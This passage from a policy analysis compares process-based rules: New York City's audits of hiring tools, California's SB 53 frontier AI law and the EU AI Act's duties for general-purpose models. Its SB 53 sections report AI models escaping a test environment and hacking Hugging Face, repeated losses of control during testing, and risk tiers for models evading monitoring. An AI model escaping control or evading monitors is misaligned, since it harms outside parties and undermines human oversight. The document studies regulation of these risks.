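The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that ranks CVs or scores applicants' answers. An employer may use one for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Employers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

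The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex and race category, then divides each share by the highest one. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 40 men and 24 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

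Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 does not set this or any other threshold. An employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.6 if it publishes the ratio and notifies candidates. Failing to publish breaks the law even if the ratio is 0.95. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, which DCWP does not enforce.

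Local Law 144 is a process-based rule, even though the document it requires contains a measured result. Its supporters hoped that applicants would avoid employers with bad impact ratios, and that employers would then demand fairer software.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might spend. The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, including 11 employers that had published both.

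The other 373 employers published no audit, but they did not necessarily break the law. Software falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a human's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes their hiring, so two companies can use the same software and correctly reach different answers. An employer that publishes nothing may use no such software, may consider itself exempt, or may be hiding a bad audit. An outsider can't tell which, and so can't count the employers that break the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

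Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. The sample was mostly companies that recruit Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent over a year looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although more than 98 per cent of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some of that software is probably too simple for the law to cover, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

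### Reasons to hide a bad ratio

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer free evidence. It may also attract the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day for a single violation, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. So an employer with a bad result may find it cheaper to break the publication rule than to follow it.

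Some employers seem to have made this choice. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Yet nearly all of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

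Other employers do publish unflattering results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

### What the published figure leaves out

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women and the tool selected them all, the rate for women would be 95 out of 150, which is higher than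 the rate for men.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

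The median is also a poor guide to how employers use scores. In another invented case, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 14 men and 6 women. The ratio at that cut-off is 0.43, and the law does not require the auditor to report that figure.

Employers and auditors can also influence the result through their choice of data. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same software, so a company's published audit may contain little or no information about its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which applicants' scores came from a random number function, which would tend to make any tool look fair. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors may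 exclude certain periods from the historical data as long as they disclose the exclusion. An auditor who wanted a better ratio could try several periods and report the best result.

### The Comptroller's audit

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, although applicants often cannot tell that software has assessed them. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

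Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that DCWP received very few complaints. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the number as two in two years. The city's telephone hotline was part of the reason. When the Comptroller's staff called it with test complaints about hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller to the hotline was told to take the complaint to the employer.

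DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had published the results. A full investigation might have cleared some of these. But DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

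The review also could not have found employers that ignored the law altogether, even with better checking, because DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled those lists.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether DCWP could have looked for violations without a complaint. Kelley and Rogers (2025) write that it has no authority to start investigations, and Wright and colleagues take a similar view. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law does allow DCWP to look for violations without a complaint, but that the agency rarely did so. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

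### The city's response

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it was unlikely to find any by examining only employers with published audits.

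DCWP has since become a more aggressive regulator in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the agency more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (The Chief, October 2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 25 of 2026 also orders a study of how hiring software and other algorithms affect employees.

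It is less clear how much of this new effort has gone into Local Law 144. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still said stricter enforcement would follow "if" DCWP carried out the recommendations. WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools, but Levine's early work has also covered pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights.

### Whether the ratios changed hiring

Some employers stopped using the software in New York, which is the clearest sign of changed behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes a similar reaction. Dropping the software could help applicants if it was biased, but could also harm them, because the human recruiters who replace it may be more biased and employers don't have to publish ratios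 for recruiters' decisions.

There is little evidence that employers made the tools fairer. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits from 2023 and 2024, but found a 2024 version for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and many did not identify the version of the software. A better ratio could therefore reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or different data. Even a reliable improvement would concern only one stage of hiring, so it would not show whether the employer hired more people from the disadvantaged group.

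Applicants probably put little pressure on employers, since they could seldom find or understand the audits. The students in Wright and colleagues' study often gave up looking after clicking through 17 or more pages. The city has no central collection of audits like the federal register where anyone can look up a factory's toxic releases.

### Would a pass mark have helped?

Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 would then have to change something. The figures below are also invented and show three ways to reach 0.8 in the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women.

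| Change | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 24 | 0.6 |
| Select more women | 40 | 32 | 0.8 |
| Select fewer men | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Let most applicants through to a human recruiter | 80 | 68 | 0.85 |

The first change helps eight more women reach the next stage, for instance because the employer dropped a criterion unrelated to the job. The second improves the ratio without helping any woman advance. The third moves the real selection to a recruiter whose decisions no auditor checks, so the employer could hire the same people as before.

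A pass mark would also give employers a stronger reason to choose data that produces a favourable result, or to claim that a human makes the decision and the law does not apply. When a group is small, a single selection could determine whether even an honest employer passes. If the most successful group has a selection rate of 0.5 and a tool selects two of five Native American applicants, their ratio is 0.8, but if it selects only one, the ratio is 0.4. The current rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids such swings but hides how the tool treats those applicants.

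A minimum ratio would therefore have done little good on its own, and might mainly have produced better-looking audits. It would have had a better chance of working if the law had also covered every tool that scores or ranks applicants, as Wright and colleagues propose, and required employers to register an audit with the city before using the tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. DCWP would then know which employers to check, and could compare the audit with the employer's own applicants and cut-offs.

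The federal four-fifths rule already serves as an informal pass mark, but how much it matters to employers depends on who enforces discrimination law. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking a basic protection that helps ensure hiring tests reflect what a job requires. If federal enforcement weakens, employers have less to fear from publishing a ratio below four-fifths and less reason to improve it.

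Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. This makes employers liable for the result without giving them a number to aim for, but someone still has to detect the effect. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. Cunningham and Witt explain that courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test, but it will also reward token tests unless judges look at the results more closely than they looked at the anti-discrimination policies in Edelman's study.

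## California's frontier AI law and the duty to follow one's own framework

Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to follow safety rules that they write themselves. The developers decide what to measure and what to do about the results, whereas New York City tells employers what to measure but lets them ignore the result. Developers began making similar promises to the White House in 2023, but faced no penalty for breaking them.

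### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the models' limits, and protect the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

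Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored all 16 companies on these questions, using only what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

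Companies did well on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made neither got full marks. The average for protecting model weights, which is expensive and which customers do not see, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

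A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would also score zero. A good score is weak evidence too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to the wording of the commitments, such as "empowering trust and safety teams", which doesn't specify what would count as a breach.

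### What SB 53 requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take precautions and let the state sue them over serious harm. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned those recommendations into law in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill.

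SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500m count as large and have extra duties.

| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All; large developers must summarise their risk assessments | By the day of release |
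| Send the state a summary of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Leave whistleblowers unpunished | All; large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel | At all times |

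The safety framework concerns catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The company must describe in its framework how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and who inside the company makes sure this happens.

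The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A large developer that breaks these rules, including by not following its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1m per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The attorney general can also act against a company that makes materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

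SB 53 is a process-based rule. It sets no maximum level of risk, and the state does not approve a framework before it takes effect. A developer has to say how it uses outside evaluators but does not have to hire an independent auditor. SB 53 and the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals both require companies to write a plan, but only SB 53 requires them to carry it out.

### Why a vaguer promise is safer

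The duty to carry out the plan gives companies a reason to write a weaker one. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every model for two weeks before release, while another promises to seek outside testing "where appropriate". Both then release a model after four days of testing because a rival is about to launch a competing product. The public faces the same risk from each model, but only the developer with the specific promise has broken the law, so its lawyers will probably suggest the vaguer wording next year.

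SB 53 limits a company's freedom to write a weak framework. The framework must cover every topic on the law's list. If the company weakens a promise, it must publish the change and explain it within a month, and journalists and competitors will notice. The EU also has requirements for the same companies' frameworks. But SB 53 sets no minimum for how strict a promise must be, and a company can avoid a $1m penalty by changing a few words in its framework.

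A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much wording can matter. The coding model, released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI classified as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argued that OpenAI's main internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required extra safeguards for a model with this classification, to prevent it from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI had not applied them, so the Midas Project claimed that it had violated SB 53.

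OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, responded that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not rule out that the model could work this way, because an earlier and weaker model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026).

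A regulator would find it hard to penalise a company for breaking a rule that can reasonably mean two things, so ambiguity benefits the company even if nobody intended it. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project writes that companies seem to abandon safety commitments when they conflict with releasing a model, and that developers write the standards they are graded against. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter standards and looks for violations, so its cases do not show how often companies keep their commitments.

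### Three releases without risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the one it needs in the EU. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework in use and described it as covering practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. For all except manipulation, OpenAI defined three tiers of increasing danger. A model at tier 1 for loss of control deceives people only in narrow situations set up to make it do so. At tier 2 it can reliably avoid detection by various kinds of monitoring, and at tier 3 monitoring can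 no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since broken SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no risk tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

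OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

The text of the framework supports each side in part.

| Question | For the Midas Project | For OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have to assign tiers? | It wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk | It wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" |
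| Did it have to assess loss of control? | It wrote that it currently estimates how likely and severe this harm is | It called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" |
| Did it have to publish the result? | It wrote that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches | It did not promise to publish the tier itself |

The Midas Project has the better argument on loss of control. If OpenAI assessed this risk under its framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result. If it did not, it has to explain why an assessment was not appropriate or practicable for its most capable models. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made the assessment, just as they could not tell why most New York employers had published no bias audit. The case is weaker for cyberattacks, because OpenAI published an assessment of that risk and omitted only the label.

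A published tier might not have changed much, because the framework does not specify which safeguards each tier requires. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI itself decides what is appropriate and acceptable. If the attorney general treated each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3m.

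OpenAI may have had good reasons for keeping two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and applies regardless of how much computing power a model took to train, so it fits neither law exactly. An internal policy is also easier to update if not every change has legal consequences. But as a result, OpenAI keeps its more ambitious safety practices in one document and its legally binding promises in another, more cautious one. This differs from the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, because here the internal policy may be the more serious document.

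### An incident below the reporting threshold

Loss of control had already happened by then. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, when the models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

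SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. State officials said it did not meet the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What a developer must report | How the July incident compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
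| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1bn of damage | Far less known harm |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Control lost, but no known death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Debatable |

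The rule on deception is the only one that a developer can trigger before anyone gets hurt. It has several conditions, and a company could dispute each of them for the July incident. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they did so by deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI was also testing the models at the time, though it was testing their ability to hack, not whether they would escape.

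Because the threshold is based on deaths and injuries, the state learns little from near misses. This is a serious weakness in a law about rare disasters, because near misses provide most of the evidence about them. A factory inspector who heard only about fatal explosions would not find out about a valve that failed while the tank was empty.

The duty to follow one's own framework has no such threshold. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outside access by default, and that it continuously monitors them. Failing to do so could violate SB 53 even if nobody was hurt. But one escape does not prove such a failure, because OpenAI did not promise that these controls would work, and a company can isolate and monitor a model as promised but do it badly.

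### What OpenAI and Senator Wiener wanted

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

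OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident: model behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face without requiring proof of physical harm. It would probably not cover a model that took over part of its own developer's systems, or one that used another organisation's computers without touching confidential data.

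Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, argued that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, which would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in a way no user had asked for. Wiener has a strong case on incident reporting, because the July escape fits that description much better than it fits the definitions in SB 53. SB 1047 would also have required yearly independent audits. It might have failed in other ways, and its opponents, including eight of California's members of Congress, feared its effects on the industry.

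OpenAI also changed its practices without waiting for a new law. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A company would be unlikely to accept that much overhead for a purely symbolic safeguard, though spending money on monitoring does not show that it works.

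### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which both apply to any business, but not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public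 by saying it tested models under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The company said it takes the problem seriously and had cooperated constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

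What the state has to prove depends on which law it uses. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to find a promise in the framework and show that OpenAI broke it. A public nuisance case is about the danger the company created, so a vaguely worded framework protects the company less. Public nuisance is closer to an outcome-based rule, but a judge has to decide afterwards what counts as an unacceptable danger, and the company gets no clear limit in advance.

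The Unfair Competition Law works differently because part of the case rests on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards. A company that had said less would have misled fewer people, so this part of the suit may give other developers another reason to promise less.

In the lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI, by contrast, says it cooperated. If Bonta is right, even an attorney general with subpoena powers could not get a full list of incidents within about six weeks. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report only the incidents that met the law's threshold.

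### New York, Illinois and Congress

Other states have followed California's approach. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the bills state legislators introduced after the veto of SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to SB 53.

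New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As in California, large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, though the shorter deadline will do little about incidents they don't have to report. Penalties will be up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. This office could matter more than the larger penalty, because its specialised staff can learn to spot an empty framework, whereas an attorney general has to deal with every kind of lawbreaking in the state.

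Illinois has taken the same approach with SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with the California and New York laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks. If there is such a consensus, the weaknesses of self-written frameworks will spread with these laws.

The same design could become national law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois measures into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A single standard would spare companies from following several similar laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already argued against using SB 53 this way, mainly because the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies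 comply. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough". Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one.

### Trust but verify

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence before choosing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that because AI changes so quickly, legislating early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies help check their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and says more steps should follow.

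This is a reasonable defence of letting developers write their own frameworks, and it resembles Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based rules. Nobody knows the right test for loss of control, and if a legislature had prescribed one in 2025, it would probably have chosen badly. The dispute over risk tiers also shows that a published framework has some value, because without one the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's reports with.

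But the argument depends on verification, and the Carnegie analysis identifies several gaps in California's approach. The state needs more organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies' claims, and it has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve faster than anyone can check them. The analysis treats the level of detail in frameworks as an open question for the state. More detail would leave less room for phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable".

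Several of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, one adviser works at OpenAI, and another writer works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves need not have influenced the report, but they show how few people have the expertise to check developers and are not also potential hires.

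Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend for now on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The main events of 2026 fit that expectation. A campaign group noticed the missing risk tiers by reading OpenAI's publications, and OpenAI disclosed the July incident itself.

Outside evaluators could find problems that do not appear in any publication, but SB 53 gives them no right to examine a model, so the developer decides what they see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive.

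## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers many of the same developers as California's SB 53 and also relies on safety frameworks they write themselves. But in the EU, a developer has to justify its safety decisions to a regulator that can test the model and order changes. The European Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had used them to ask questions and had not announced any fines.

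### What Article 55 requires

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every company that offers one must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the abilities of the most powerful models and that could do large-scale harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay",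 and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Evaluating, documenting and reporting are process-based duties. The duty to mitigate risk concerns the outcome, but the Act sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who drafted the guidance on Article 55, who expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones. A regulator that had to read hundreds of risk assessments would have little time to check any of them.

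### A framework and a report for each model

The guidance is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary for developers. The chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the few lines of Article 55 into two main documents.

The first is a company-wide safety framework. The developer divides each major risk into tiers of increasing danger, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework. It must also review the framework at least once a year and record whether it has broken its own rules.

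The second document is a report on each model. Before release, the developer identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The report must explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection prevents a company from picking its most reassuring examples.

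The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires more outside scrutiny than SB 53. A signatory must have independent evaluators test its model unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. After release, the signatory must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

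The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident involving a model, counted from when the developer learns of the model's role.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |

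A cyberattack counts even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which fell below California's reporting threshold, fits the second row.

### What a developer gains by signing

A developer that signs the Code knows in advance what kind of evidence the AI Office expects. A developer that neither signs nor follows an official European standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, which the Commission then assesses. This could cost more and leave the developer less certain that the Commission will accept its approach.

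Signing the Code does not protect a company from being found in breach. Samwald and colleagues write that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". This gives the Commission and the courts a reason to examine a company's policies, whereas American judges in Edelman's study often accepted policies unexamined. A short-staffed office may still treat a complete file as sufficient.

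Complete files are also becoming easier to produce. In August 2025, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a template framework based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and blanks for the company to fill in. METR says the template is not necessarily its idea of a good framework. The template should help small developers without policy lawyers, but it also makes a well-organised framework weaker evidence of effort.

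### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable

A few parts of the Code set substantive requirements. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning they should still work when someone tries to get around them. Risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Most importantly, a developer may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

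The developer makes that decision. It sets the criteria, applies them with a safety margin it considers appropriate, and writes the justification. It may express its risk estimate as a probability, but a label such as "moderate" is also enough.

Suppose two developers each find that their model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 10 to 20 per cent. The first developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once the chance passes 15 per cent, while the second's requires them only once it passes 30 per cent. Both developers follow their frameworks, but the first has to delay its release and the second may go ahead.

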